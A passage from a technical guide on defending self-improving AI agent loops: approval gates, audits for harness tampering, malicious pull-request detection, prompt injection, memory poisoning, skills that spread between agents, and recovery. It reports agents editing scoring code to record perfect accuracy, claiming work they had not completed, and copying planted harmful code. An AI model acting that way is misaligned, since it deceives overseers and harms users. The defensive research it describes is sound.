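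| Reproduce the problem | Makes short and long test bookings on the old code | Each booking pays the fee once | A harmful fix for a real fault |
| Bind the approval | Approves one exact version, or rejects it | Rejects it, because there is no fault | Code that the system fetches after approval |

The platform should put the origin label at the top of the pull request, with the number of separate accounts behind the request, the dates of the reports and a link to the original records. Companies that don't let staff read customers' conversations, such as Factory, could show the counts and dates to every approver and let a few authorised people open the text when a change affects money, access or personal data. The engineer should read the original as a claim to check, because a well-written false complaint can persuade a person as easily as it can persuade an agent.

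To check a change against the stated problem, the engineer first reads the edited lines and writes a sentence about what they do, then compares it with the agent's description. In NVIDIA's test, that sentence would have mentioned a delay but no new greeting. The engineer can also ask whether the fault would return without each edit. If it wouldn't, the edit belongs in a separate pull request with its own reason.

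This comparison has limits because every line in the cleaning-fee change is about the cleaning fee, and the flawed Linux patches also contained nothing irrelevant. Catching changes like these takes someone who knows the surrounding code.

The quickest way to check the problem independently is to run the agent's new test on the old code. A test for a real fault should fail before the fix and pass after it. The cleaning-fee test passes both times, because a weekend guest was never charged twice. From this one-minute check, the engineer would know that the agent hadn't demonstrated the fault.

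The engineer should then try to cause the fault with inputs the agent didn't choose. The agent's own report of success is a poor substitute for this test. In one set of runs that Jarmak describes, a model submitted finished work every time but had solved only 44% of the tasks, according to an external check. If the engineer can't reproduce a rare fault, the loop could propose extra logging instead of a fix and wait for better evidence.

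Reproducing the problem behind all 50 monthly pull requests would take nearly 17 hours at 20 minutes each. The company could instead run the new test on the old code for every pull request, and reproduce the problem only for changes involving payments, access or guests' data and for a random sample of the rest. The sample should be random because an attacker may then aim for changes that look unimportant.

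### Approving exact content

The last step prevents someone from changing the code after the approver has looked at it. In Plugin4Shell, a vulnerability the security company Air Security disclosed in September 2026, a safeguard recorded the approved version but didn't enforce it.

Coding agents install plugins from online marketplaces. To prevent unreviewed changes, a marketplace ties each plugin to a commit hash, a 40-character code that identifies one snapshot of the plugin's code. In *Plugin4Shell*, Constantin (2026) explains that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all requested the reviewed snapshot but didn't check that they had installed it. Whoever controlled a plugin's repository could substitute different code without any action by the user, and an affected agent could still report that it had installed the approved version.

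The fix is for the agent to check which snapshot is actually there after fetching the plugin, and to stop if it isn't the approved one. Anthropic and OpenAI released fixes. As of 21 September, Microsoft hadn't released one for Copilot, and Google had said it wouldn't fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product.

A loop can make the same mistake if its release program relies on a pull request's number or a branch's name, since the code behind either can change. The platform should record the hash of the version the engineer approved. Immediately before release, the program should hash the code it has and stop if the two hashes differ. Jarmak applies a similar rule to automated tests, tying each result to the code version, test version and environment that produced it. A corrected change gets a new identity, so an old result can't apply to it.

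Other changes may merge while a pull request is waiting, and then nobody has reviewed the combined version. The platform can require the engineer to approve that version, though this means some repeated work when the repository is busy. The hash doesn't cover anything the build downloads, so the approved files need to specify exact dependency versions and their hashes.

### Measuring how much the gate catches

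An owner can estimate the approval gate's recall, the share of bad changes it catches, by mixing a few deliberately faulty changes into normal reviews. The owner should tell staff beforehand that such tests take place. The platform should block the release of these changes even if someone approves them. The changes should resemble what an attacker would want, such as a plausible fix for a fault that doesn't exist. The share of good changes that engineers reject during the same period is the false-positive rate.

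A small test gives only a rough estimate of the share of planted changes that engineers catch. If they catch 14 of 20, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. The same exercise can test how descriptions influence reviewers if half of them review without the descriptions. About 40 reviews of faulty changes in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in *SkillJack*. A small company could take a year or more to collect that many reviews, so several companies might do better to pool their results.

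Even good recall isn't enough against an attacker who can keep trying. If approvers catch a share r of harmful changes and n of them reach the gate, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − rⁿ

provided each review is independent. With a recall of 80% and ten attempts, that is about 89%. If the company treats the first catch as an attack, traces the source and blocks it before another change can merge, the attacker succeeds only when the first attempt gets through, which is a 20% chance. An engineer who closes a suspicious pull request as an ordinary bad fix gives up that advantage, so the review page needs a way to report it to whoever handles security.

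## Automated checks before and after a change is merged

An engineer can read fifty pull requests a month with some care, but not ten thousand a week. Language models can read that many. They also make mistakes, so their usefulness depends on their recall and false-positive rate.

### Testing auditors on matched edits

*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) reports the measurement closest to an improvement loop. It studies agents that rewrite their own harness to score higher on test tasks. Some edits raise the score without making the agent more capable, or break a rule about what the agent may access or which results it must keep. The paper calls this harness tampering. In its example, two lines in a long and mostly useful change replace the agent's measured accuracy with a perfect score just before the program saves it.

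Real histories have no labels showing which edits are tampering, so the researchers planted their own edits. They took recorded changes from three self-improving systems (HyperAgents, DGM and AFlow) and had a model, GPT 5.6 Sol, write between one and five pairs of edits for each. Both edits in a pair belong in the same place and appear to serve the same purpose, but only one breaks a rule. An auditor therefore can't identify the tampering from its location or the model's coding style.

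Each auditor had two tasks. In classification, it judged whether lines the researchers pointed out were tampering. In localisation, it searched the whole change for tampering, which is closer to real review. Eight of the auditors were language models working from a prompt. The other two, the simple text classifier fastText and a fine-tuned version of the small model Qwen 3.5 9B, were trained on similar examples.

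| Auditor | Classification accuracy | Localisation recall | Localisation false-positive rate | Cost of the localisation test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 87.6% | 86.7% | 9.3% | $244 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 84.2% | 9.4% | $169 |
| GPT 5.6 Terra | 89.1% | 79.0% | 6.2% | $93 |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 89.6% | 74.9% | 6.3% | $8 |
| Grok 4.6 | 83.6% | 59.8% | 3.2% | $120 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.0% | 58.7% | 7.4% | $69 |
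| Qwen 3.5 9B | 53.7% | 48.2% | 35.2% | $4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 56.0% | 24.8% | 0.2% | $15 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, fine-tuned | 53.5% | 83.4% | 81.2% | $4 |
| fastText | 56.2% | 31.3% | 9.5% | Not given |

Opus 5 and Luna were almost equally accurate when the researchers told them which lines to check. Opus 5 was clearly better at finding the lines itself, but it cost about 21 times as much as Luna. The fine-tuned Qwen model had nearly the same recall as Opus 5, but only because it flagged most of what it was given, including 81.2% of the harmless edits.

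Auditors were worse at explaining what was wrong. In localisation, Opus 5 named the right kind of violation for only 55% of the harmful edits. So a person who receives an alarm may have to work out the problem from the code.

The false-positive rates are hard to apply to ordinary work. They cover harmless edits written to resemble harmful ones, which are probably harder to judge than most edits, but they don't count false alarms elsewhere in the same change. The test also didn't include an attacker who adapted the edits to get past a particular auditor.

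### Tampering without an attacker

Wang, Zhang and Shao then ran Luna on the published records of five real systems. Four improve their own agents or workflows. The fifth, ScientistOne, does automated research and edits its task files and shared settings instead of its harness.

| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Where findings were most common |
|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | Running the agent |
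| HyperAgents | 73.6% | Scoring the agent |
| DGM | 63.1% | Recording results |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | Running the agent |
| AFlow | 18.3% | Scoring the agent |

The agents made these edits while trying to improve their results, without anyone having planted text for them to read. This suggests that an owner needs to check a loop's changes even if every input is trustworthy. The rates don't measure how often an outsider could cause such an edit.

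The percentages are based on Luna's alarms, not confirmed cases. The researchers inspected a sample of its predictions by hand, but false alarms could still account for many of the findings. If Luna had a 6.3% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless edit, independently of the others, it would raise at least one false alarm in about 48% of changes containing ten such edits. Luna also misses some tampering, so the true rates could be lower or higher.

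Many of the flagged edits lasted. The best agent at the end of a run carried an average of 5.2 findings in HyperAgents and 3.5 in DGM. Some entered in the first ten iterations and were still there after 80 to 100. Both systems use agents' results to choose which ones to build on, so an edit that improves the reported result can survive.

### Why most alarms are false

Harmful changes are probably rare, so even a good auditor can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a company has 10,000 changes, of which 10 are harmful, and an auditor with the localisation rates of Opus 5 judges each change once. It catches about 8 of the harmful changes but also flags 9.4% of the other 9,990, which is 939 false alarms.

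If p is the share of changes that are harmful, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

rp ÷ (rp + f(1 − p))

With these numbers, 0.9% of alarms are real. Perfect recall would raise that share only to about 1.1%, because nearly all the alarms come from harmless changes. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.08%.

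Now suppose the company checks only 500 high-risk changes, and these contain 8 of the 10 harmful ones:

| | All 10,000 changes | 500 high-risk changes |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful changes caught | About 8 | About 7 |
| False alarms | 939 | 46 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 0.9% | 13% |
| Harmful changes missed, including unchecked ones | About 2 | About 3 |
| Time to investigate all alarms, at 20 minutes each | 316 hours | 18 hours |

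The company gives up fewer than two catches and saves almost 300 hours. It might catch more in practice, because an engineer can investigate 53 alarms properly but will probably start dismissing them if there are 947.

The saving depends on choosing the right 500 changes. A random 500 would usually include none of the harmful ones. Which files a change affects is a better guide than how suspicious it looks, so the cottage company could start with its protected files and any code that handles payments, access or guests' data. An alarm on one of those changes should stop the merge until someone has investigated. For the rest, the company could run the auditor without blocking merges and check a few alarms each week, which would also show whether the high-risk group was too narrow.

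A cheap auditor could also screen the changes for an expensive one. If Luna and Opus 5 made their mistakes independently, requiring both to flag a change would reduce the 939 false alarms to about 59 and catch about 6 of the 10 harmful changes. The reduction in false alarms would probably be smaller in practice, because a harmless edit that looks suspicious to one model may well look suspicious to the other.

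### How Datadog reviews nearly 10,000 changes a week

Datadog screens its own code this way with a system called BewAIre, which reviews nearly 10,000 pull requests a week across the company's public and internal repositories. In the October 2025 post *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs*, Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues report that a language model reads each change and information about its author, then classifies the change as benign or malicious and explains any alarm. BewAIre splits a very large change into pieces and treats the whole change as malicious if any piece is.

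An early version of BewAIre wrongly flagged more than 10% of harmless changes. Over six months, the team cut this rate to 0.03%, mainly by improving the instructions and collecting better examples. The team also ran it in the background for several months while security staff marked each alarm as true or false. At 0.03%, Datadog would get about three false alarms a week.

BewAIre's recall is less clear. Lamb and colleagues report a balanced accuracy above 93.5%. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of harmless changes correctly cleared, so if BewAIre clears 99.97% of harmless changes, its recall would be at least 87%. But these two figures may come from different sets of changes. The test set contained only hundreds of pull requests, too few to establish a false-positive rate as low as 0.03%.

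In a later version, a cheap model reads every change and passes suspicious ones to a stronger model, which can look up earlier commits, the author's history and the packages a change adds. *From single pull requests to full software packages* (Doutre, Peronnet and colleagues) reports that this setup removed all 17 false alarms on a test set of 690 changes and raised accuracy from 97.4% to 99.86%, which leaves one error. Even if all 690 changes were harmless, zero false alarms would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.4%, or around 40 a week at Datadog's volume.

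The second stage can't catch a harmful change that the first has cleared. The cheap model sometimes accepted web addresses that imitated Datadog's, because it had no way to look them up. The team fixed this with an ordinary program that checks addresses against a list of likely imitations.

In February 2026, an account called hackerbot-claw, which described itself as an AI agent, attacked nine public repositories belonging to six organisations by opening 16 pull requests and two issues. *When an AI agent came knocking* (Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper) describes what happened at Datadog. BewAIre raised an alarm 33 seconds after the first pull request opened, but an automated job had run the attacker's command 16 seconds before the alarm. That command failed. Eighteen minutes later the attacker opened a second pull request, which BewAIre also flagged, but this time the command worked.

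The attacker used it to add a harmless commit on a new branch. Datadog's rules prevented changes to the main branch or released versions and stopped automated jobs from approving pull requests. The attacker also couldn't access any critical passwords. BewAIre detected both attempts, but these limits contained the damage.

Datadog could probably have stopped the second attempt if the first alarm had automatically suspended jobs started by that account. Automatic suspension is practical at a false-positive rate near 0.03%, because it would briefly inconvenience only a few contributors a week, compared with hundreds at 9.4%.

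BewAIre's rates might not hold for an improvement loop. Its investigator noticed that hackerbot-claw's account was seven days old and had no followers, but the changes in a loop come from the owner's own agent. BewAIre also looks for malicious behaviour, such as stealing passwords, but the pull request that removes the cottage company's cleaning fee contains none.

Datadog sells malicious pull request detection, so it has an interest in reporting good results. Its account of the attack is more convincing than its accuracy figures because Datadog gives the times and admits that one of its workflows was vulnerable.

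### Rejecting a change for the wrong reason

An automated reviewer can block a harmful change without finding what is wrong with it. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares their own reviewer, PRGuard, with a widely used commercial one, CodeRabbit, on 31 pull requests with known security flaws. CodeRabbit blocked 24 but identified the flaw in only 16. PRGuard, using a DeepSeek model, blocked 22 and identified the flaw in 22. The comparison somewhat favours PRGuard, because an earlier PRGuard run had discovered 12 of the 31 cases.

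A block for the wrong reason is especially risky when the builder agent uses the review to revise and resubmit the change. The agent may fix only the problem the review describes, and the new version may then pass with the original flaw intact. A person should confirm the reason for a block before the agent tries again.

CodeRabbit did worst on flaws whose evidence was outside the files that the change edited, identifying none of the seven. The cleaning-fee change presents the same difficulty. PRGuard might help because it retrieves related code before it looks for a flaw. However, PRGuard wrongly blocked four or five of 50 harmless changes, depending on the model, so it would also raise too many false alarms to run as a blocking check on every change.

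Reviewing many changes together can hide a harmful one. *PRWeaver* (Wang, Cheng and Xie, 2026) tested attacks spread across several pull requests and mixed with 24 harmless ones. Three reviewing agents detected 50% to 60% of the attacks when they read each pull request separately, but only 16% to 22% when they read the whole set at once. A company that saves its changes for one nightly review could lose most of the benefit of using such agents. In a test with 16 harmless changes, letting the agents look up a repository's history while they reviewed a single change raised detection by 4 to 11 percentage points.

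### When the reviewing model reads the planted text

The text that misled an agent can also mislead the automated reviewer checking its work. In a loop, planted text may survive in the pull request's description, a code comment or a test. A reviewer that opens the original customer report to check the facts will read the planted text in full.

In *SEVRA-BENCH*, Melo, Fogliato and colleagues (2026) found that automated reviewers could reject a change with one description and approve the same code with another. They recommend that a reviewer list the claims in a description and check each against the code, the tests or independent evidence.

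PRGuard treats everything in a pull request as untrusted. It works on a sealed copy of the repository, runs none of the code and can't follow a link in the text. A fixed rule turns its findings into a decision, so the model that writes the final review can't change that decision. Chen, Wang and colleagues still list prompt injection as a risk, because planted text could influence the earlier steps that produce the findings.

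Datadog's security teams tried to fool BewAIre with prompt injections and used the results to improve it, but Lamb and colleagues don't report how often the attempts succeeded. The hackerbot-claw attack gives a little evidence about a different system, a Claude-based agent that assigns issues to teams. The attack's two issues contained instructions for the agent, which recognised and ignored both. Hamsen and colleagues still advise limiting what such agents can do, citing Anthropic's estimate that an attacker with 100 attempts has a 21.7% chance of at least one successful injection against Claude Opus 4.6.

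Using a different model for review may not help much. AIOpsDoom's false diagnoses worked against several models, so one that misleads the builder could also mislead the reviewer. Limiting what the reviewer reads is a more direct defence. The cottage company could run the reviewer twice, first on the edited code with the description and comments removed, then on the complete pull request. The second run could add concerns but not withdraw any from the first, so no text in the pull request could cancel an alarm already raised. This would cost more and raise more false alarms, because some unusual code makes sense only with its explanation. The first run could also still include planted text in test data or messages within the code.

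Some checks don't need a model to make the decision. An ordinary program can check whether a change touches a protected file, adds a package or asks for a new permission, and the wording of the change's description can't affect the result. Other programs can examine what the software does when it runs, including after an engineer has approved the change.

### What to check after merging

The cottage company could add five checks after a merge. The table applies them to two harmful changes: one that adds code to send guests' data to an outsider, and the one that removes the cleaning fee.

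| Check | Could it notice the data leak? | Could it notice the missing fee? | What people have measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare behaviour with the previous version | Yes, if the test runs the harmful code | Only if the test compares prices | Four past attacks and 100 ordinary packages |
| Release to a few users first | Only if it affects the measurements | Only if someone tracks fee income | Ordinary faults and business results |
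| Alert on new network destinations | Yes, unless the data goes to a familiar one | No | A real attack caught, but no error rates |
| Alert on new permissions or unusual use of access | Only if the leak requires either | No | No error rates |
| Audit old changes again | Possibly, with a better auditor | Possibly, if the auditor reads the related code | Nothing directly |

Jandali, Sheybani and colleagues (2026), in *Preflight*, measured the first of these for outside Python packages. Their system finds which parts of a package a program uses, and a language model writes short scripts that call those parts. It then runs the scripts in a sandbox on the old and new versions and records each version's network connections, file changes, newly started programs and attempts to read passwords. The result is the set of behaviours that appear only in the new version:

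new behaviours = F(new version) \ F(old version)

where F is everything the system recorded. Fixed rules turn the result into a verdict. Two serious findings make the package malicious, and one makes it suspicious.

Preflight was tested on four real attacks. LiteLLM, one of the affected packages, was tested twice because different programs use different parts of it. Preflight rated it malicious for a program that used the compromised part and clean for a program that didn't. It also rated the other three packages malicious. The verdict on DurableTask is weak evidence, because the test had no safe earlier version for comparison and two of the three suspicious connections belonged to the sandbox itself.

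In a separate test on two of the attacks, scripts that only loaded the package, without calling its functions, detected neither. Preflight raised no false alarms on 100 ordinary packages, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%.

According to *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (2026), industry participants at a 2025 meeting on supply-chain security suggested a simpler form of this check: showing reviewers when a package gains the ability to open files, start programs or use the network. Reviewers would then see what a change allows the software to do as well as the code itself.

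Before each release of its own code, the cottage company could make the same 200 test bookings on the old and new versions. It should compare the price of every booking as well as the network connections. The cleaning-fee change would open no new connection, but it would lower the price of each long stay by exactly one cleaning fee. Someone outside the loop should choose the bookings, since an agent that chose them based on the same false report might include only short stays.

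### Releasing to a few users first

In a staged release, a company gives a new version to a small share of users, compares their results with everyone else's, and expands the release if nothing looks wrong. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) calls this standard practice in software engineering and notes that research on it judges new versions by users' engagement or the system's performance. Those measurements work for ordinary faults, such as a page that loads slowly, but a planted change can leave both engagement and performance unaffected.

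The missing cleaning fee might even look like an improvement, because long stays would be cheaper and more guests might complete their bookings. The company would have to track income from the fee itself, and it could wait a long time for enough data. If it gets 40 bookings a day, one in ten of them for a long stay, and releases the new version to 5% of guests, that version would handle about one long stay every five days.

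*Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (2026) describes a more developed system, in which health checks compare a test group with a control group at each phase of a release. Meta also tracks each check's recall and its precision, the share of its alarms that are real, and shows both to the people responsible for the check. A smaller company could do the same without the rest of the system to identify checks that produce only false alarms.

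The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends rolling an AI agent back to its previous version if a staged release triggers leak alerts or an unusual pattern of tool use. This could help when a loop edits an agent's instructions. If the cottage company's assistant started opening other guests' bookings, the pattern would be visible in the small group that received the change first, unless the harmful instruction took effect only in a rare situation.

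### Alerts on new connections and permissions

Attackers who steal data have to send it somewhere, so a connection to a new destination can reveal an attack that looked harmless in the code. StepSecurity's *Detections* describes a commercial monitor for automated jobs on GitHub. The monitor learns which destinations each job normally contacts and, once that pattern is stable, raises an alert when the job contacts a new one.

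In March 2025 this method exposed the compromise of tj-actions/changed-files, a component that many projects used in their automated jobs. According to StepSecurity, its monitor flagged the component when it detected network traffic to an unexpected destination. The destination belonged to GitHub's own text-sharing service, so a list of known malicious sites might not have included it.

In another post, StepSecurity reports that the same monitor flagged an unexpected installation of Microsoft Defender, a security program. The alert was correct about the change but didn't indicate an attack. StepSecurity doesn't publish recall or false-positive rates for these alerts, so an owner can't tell from its examples how many attacks the monitor misses.

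An improvement loop could make the normal pattern less reliable. If a harmful change is already running when the monitor starts learning, its connections become part of that pattern. A loop that often adds legitimate services will also trigger many alerts. The cottage company could require each pull request to list any new destinations it needs, and have the engineer approve the list with the code. An alert would then mean that the software had contacted an unapproved destination, not just a new one, so it would be easier to investigate.

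StepSecurity's alerts on access tokens work in a similar way. By default, the monitor records a token's usual countries over seven days and its usual rate of activity over 24 active hours. It raises an alert if someone uses the token from a new country, or if the token makes at least 30 requests in an hour and that is ten times its usual number. A misled agent would probably trigger neither alert, because it uses its ordinary token from its ordinary location. For the cottage company's agents, an alert on any new permission would be more useful, since an administrator outside the loop has to approve each new permission and should recognise one that nobody requested.

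StepSecurity also raises an alert when a job modifies source files during a build. This alert is aimed at the kind of file swap that attackers used against SolarWinds. The owner of a loop may need to list the build steps that legitimately write files, or the alert could fire too often to be useful.

### Auditing old changes again

A harmful change that passes every check may stay in place for months, and by then a better auditor may be available. In the harness-tampering test, recall rose from 74.9% with Luna to 86.7% with Sol, a more expensive model in the same family. An owner who screened changes with the weaker model could therefore find harmful ones it missed by auditing them again, but researchers haven't yet measured how many a second audit finds.

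Datadog saves BewAIre's verdict on each software package to avoid paying for the same analysis twice. However, a package that an earlier version of the detector wrongly cleared could keep its clean verdict after the detector improves. An owner can avoid this by recording which model and instructions produced each verdict, and letting the verdict expire when either changes.

The time people spend investigating false alarms is probably a bigger obstacle than the cost of the model, since Opus 5 worked through all 1,801 localisation samples for about $169. If the cottage company re-audited a year's 600 changes with a 9.4% false-positive rate, it would get about 56 false alarms. The 60 or so changes to protected files would produce only about six, so the company should start with those. A person also needs to check agent-written skills, because detectors have performed poorly on them.

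The auditor should read the current files as well as the old changes, since damage can build up over several edits. It also needs the tickets and logs that led to each change. Without them, it could see that the cleaning-fee edit removed a charge, but not that the only evidence for removing it was three complaints from one guest.

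## Removing a harmful change that was already accepted

Suppose a second audit finds a harmful change that the cottage company merged three weeks ago. Undoing the change and deleting the text that led to it is enough if nothing else has used the text, but agents may already have based other changes, notes and skills on it.

In this example, the compromise starts on 2 March with one log record. It contains a false browser error, with the explanation that calendar downloads fail because the site checks the guest's login each time. The investigator accepts this explanation and writes a report. The builder then proposes removing the login check from calendar downloads and, in a second change, from booking receipts. Engineers approve both changes. An agent turns the receipts change into a skill for fixing slow downloads, and agents later use that skill as a model for three more, covering invoices,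 guest lists and cleaning rotas. The receipts include the cottages' door codes, so a stranger who finds a receipt's web address can get into a cottage.

The record has led to one report, two merged changes, one skill and three later skills. Deleting it leaves those seven items in place.

### What a deletion leaves behind

When an item is deleted from an agent's memory, the memory system rarely removes everything derived from it. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six such systems by deleting a source, correcting it or making it obsolete. Afterwards, agents could still use 69.8% to 94.3% of the affected items, which included summaries, saved results and skills.

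Marking a record as withdrawn may not help either. Many memory systems keep outdated facts as history and mark them invalid. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) gave five systems a revoked policy and its replacement, then asked an ordinary question about the subject. None of the systems enforced the revocation in every case. Two returned both policies and always ranked the revoked one higher. Agents using these two systems saw the text of each policy but not the mark showing that one was revoked, and they took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials.

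An owner could ask the agent to clean up its own memory. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 310 cases on 24 combinations of harness, memory system and model. The planted content stayed in memory in 84.2% of cases and led to the intended harm in 50.3%. When asked to repair the poisoned memories, the agents removed the harmful content in 86.3% of cases, but they removed it and kept all the legitimate memories they were supposed to keep in only 56.1%. An owner who checked only that the harmful memory was gone could miss the loss of legitimate ones.

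The repair rate depended heavily on the harness. GPT-5.5 with the memory system A-MEM repaired 93% of poisoned cases in OpenClaw but 24% in another harness, Hermes. The cleanup request was deliberately general and didn't name the harmful memory, so a person who can identify it may get better results. Promptfoo's *Persistent Agent Memory Poisoning and Incomplete Repair*, a catalogue entry on the same study, adds that the 56.1% covers only cases where the poisoning worked, so it isn't directly comparable with the 50.3%.

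### Copies that outlive the original

The three later skills in the cottage example are the hardest to find because agents wrote them without reading the false record. *EVOMAL* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of copying in coding agents that kept a library of skills as working code and read the five most relevant ones before writing a new skill. The researchers planted eight harmful skills among 232 ordinary ones. The agents never ran the planted skills, but used them as examples and copied the harmful code into their own.

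In tests of six models on 153 software tasks, the agents wrote a new harmful skill in 20.3% to 41.8% of tasks, depending on the model. One pass through the tasks increased the number of harmful skills from eight to between 39 and 72. Nearly all the copied code ran, though the sandbox held only fake passwords. The researchers had made the harmful code look like a required part of each skill, which encouraged copying. Without that disguise, DeepSeek-V4-Pro still copied it in 11.1% of tasks.

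Wu and colleagues then ran five more rounds, each time replacing half the library with skills the agents had just written. They removed the planted skills after the initial round, but three of the six models stayed affected. In round five, Qwen3 still wrote harmful skills in 68% of tasks, about the same as when the planted skills stayed in the library. Gemma4 reached 29.4%, and Devstral's rate held steady. The rate fell back immediately for DeepSeek and MiniMax, and slowly for GPT-OSS.

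The researchers explain the difference with a formula from the study of epidemics. The average number of new harmful skills that each existing one produces in a round is

ρ = c × q × φ

where c is the chance that an agent copies the harmful code from a skill it reads, q is how often agents retrieve that skill in a round, and φ is the share of new skills that stay in the library. The infection can keep going if ρ is above 1 and dies out if it is below. DeepSeek copied more readily than Gemma4 (66.7% against 60.0%), but its skills were too specialised for later tasks to retrieve. Qwen3 and Gemma4 wrote general-purpose skills that kept coming up. The formula is only a rough guide, since the researchers' estimate of ρ wrongly predicted that DeepSeek's infection would last. Even so, an owner who is short of time should check the most general skills first.

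Like the changes in Thompson's compiler and the skills in *SkillJack*, these copies can outlast the source of the harm.

Automated detectors had trouble with both the planted skills and the copies:

| Detector | Planted skills caught | Harmless library skills flagged | Agents' harmful copies caught | Agents' harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of known harmful names | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
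| Code scanner | 100% | 8% | 85% | 19% |
| Code scanner, after a one-line change to the harmful code | 25% | 8% | 7% | 19% |
| Safety classifier | 25% | 1% | 2% | 7% |
| Injection classifier | 100% | 47% | 11% | 43% |

The researchers put every planted skill's name on the name list, but it flagged none of the 275 copies because the agents had given them new names. Someone cleaning up after an attack has an advantage over these detectors because they know what the harmful code does. The cottage company can check whether a skill produces pages that open without a login, whatever the skill is called.

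### Short warnings and a signed quarantine

Wu and colleagues had more success with a fixed four-line warning in the system prompt, the standing instructions that an agent's owner writes. They told the agent to distrust code that is presented as mandatory and not to copy it. The warning cut the rate of new harmful skills to at most 6.7%, or one task in a group of 15. In the main tests, the rate was at most 1.8%, and the number of tasks completed did not drop significantly.

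Because a model can ignore a warning, the researchers pair the warning with a signed quarantine gate. Skills written by agents go into a separate store, and no agent can retrieve them until a curator signs them. If nobody can forge the signature and the curator doesn't sign a harmful copy, the infection can't spread from one agent-written skill to the next. The gate doesn't stop a harmful skill already in the trusted library from affecting agents that read it. It also slows learning, since new skills must wait for review.

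*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied a different kind of spread, in which agents adopt ideas and goals and pass them on to other agents, and found that a short warning worked against it. The researchers tested teams of six agents on a shared coding project, and chains of agents that met briefly and lost their context between sessions. The ideas survived in the chains because agents had saved them in files.

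The researchers judged the risk real but currently limited. Harmful ideas spread less readily than harmless ones, and a brief warning protected agents almost completely, even against messages they had developed to overcome it. The researchers also found no sign of very successful spread on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. In the chains, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

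Agents passed an idea on 55% of the time if it was saved in the file they loaded at the start of every session, but only 17% of the time if it was saved elsewhere. A cleanup of several agents should therefore begin with their start-up files.

Warnings help less once harmful text has been saved. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) reports that a defence in the prompt greatly reduced how often agents saved harmful instructions, but gave limited protection against those already saved. In *EvoSkill Injection* (2026), two such defences reduced harmful responses without stopping agents from creating, storing and developing malicious skills. The cottage company's bad skill might not trigger a warning, because it looks like ordinary advice about slow downloads.

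### The recovery procedure

These studies support the following order, though none of them tested the whole sequence on an improvement loop.

1. **Stop the loop.** The company pauses its agents, ends their open sessions and blocks merges and releases. It also switches off receipt downloads, because the live site is still exposing door codes. Zhao and colleagues likewise withdraw every affected item before repairing any of them. Skipping that step cut the repair time roughly in half, but agents could use all the bad items while the repair went on.

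2. **Preserve the evidence.** Someone copies the log record, report, pull requests, skills, agents' memories and approval records to storage that no agent can read or change. This has to come before any deletion, because the log record is the starting point for the trace. It is also urgent if the company normally deletes logs after 30 days.

3. **Trace everything derived from the suspect record.** The company looks for every item that used the record, then every item that used those, until it finds nothing new. All of them stay out of use for now, including any that look harmless.

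4. **Restore from a version that predates the record.** The version has to be from before 2 March, not just from before the first bad merge, because the false report came earlier. The company restores code, skills and agents' memories but keeps its bookings. *MemTX* (2026) describes different repairs for different items: withdraw a false belief, rebuild a summary from the remaining sources, reverse an action where possible and record any action that can't be reversed. Each rebuilt item needs thorough tests before agents use it again. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, checking only the format wrongly passed 88.6% of bad replacements, and checking only task performance passed 29.8%. The full set of checks passed none.

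5. **Replace exposed credentials.** The company changes the door code for every cottage whose receipts were open, along with any password the bad code or skills could reach. If it did this while the bad code was still running, the new codes could leak too.

6. **Re-examine changes approved by affected checks.** The builder may have altered a test so that it no longer expected a login, or a reviewing agent may have read the bad skill. Any change that relied on that test or reviewer needs another look, even if it has nothing to do with downloads. Later versions of an agent can inherit a weakened check, so the company also has to check anything the agent has changed in its own harness.

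7. **Restart with the input closed.** Browser error reports stay disconnected until the company has limited who can send them and labelled their origin. In Wu and colleagues' tests, Qwen3's rate rose from 34.6% to 66.7% over five rounds while the planted skills remained available. The company can restart one agent first, with permission only to draft changes, and repeat the tasks that went wrong before.

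### Tracing with and without lineage records

Lineage records make the third step a search along recorded links. If F is the suspect record, the affected set is

C(F) = F and everything reachable from F by following "was used to make" links

For the cottage company, the search should return the record and its seven derived items. Without lineage, people have to look for each item by its date, content or behaviour:

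| Item | With lineage records | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Report | It names the log record as a source | Search reports since 2 March for the false explanation |
| Two merged changes | Both name the report | Search the code history for removed login checks |
| First skill | It names the receipts change | Read every newer skill that deals with downloads |
| Three later skills | Each names the first skill | Run every newer skill in a sandbox and see whether its pages open without a login |

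Motwani (2026), in *Ask, Forget, Repair*, compared agents' notes with and without origin labels by planting 150 items for each of six models and later withdrawing the documents they came from. None of the planted items that the agents had saved remained when the notes were labeled, compared with 67% to 93% when they recorded no source. But the labels covered whole sessions, so withdrawing one bad document would also remove legitimate facts that an agent had noted in the same session. Motwani didn't measure how many legitimate facts would be lost.

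Lineage records have to be nearly complete. With every link in place, Zhao and colleagues' method left no affected items in use, but it left 17.7% of affected items in use when 1% of links were missing and 61.8% when 5% were missing. A single missing link can hide everything derived from the item it should have led to. If nobody recorded that the first skill came from the receipts change, the company's search would stop at the two merged changes and miss all four skills.

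Items further down the chain are easier to miss. If one link in ten is missing at random, the company has a 90% chance of finding the report, which is one link from the log record. Each of the three later skills is four links away, so the chance of finding it is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. The company should therefore search for the harmful behaviour even when it has lineage records.

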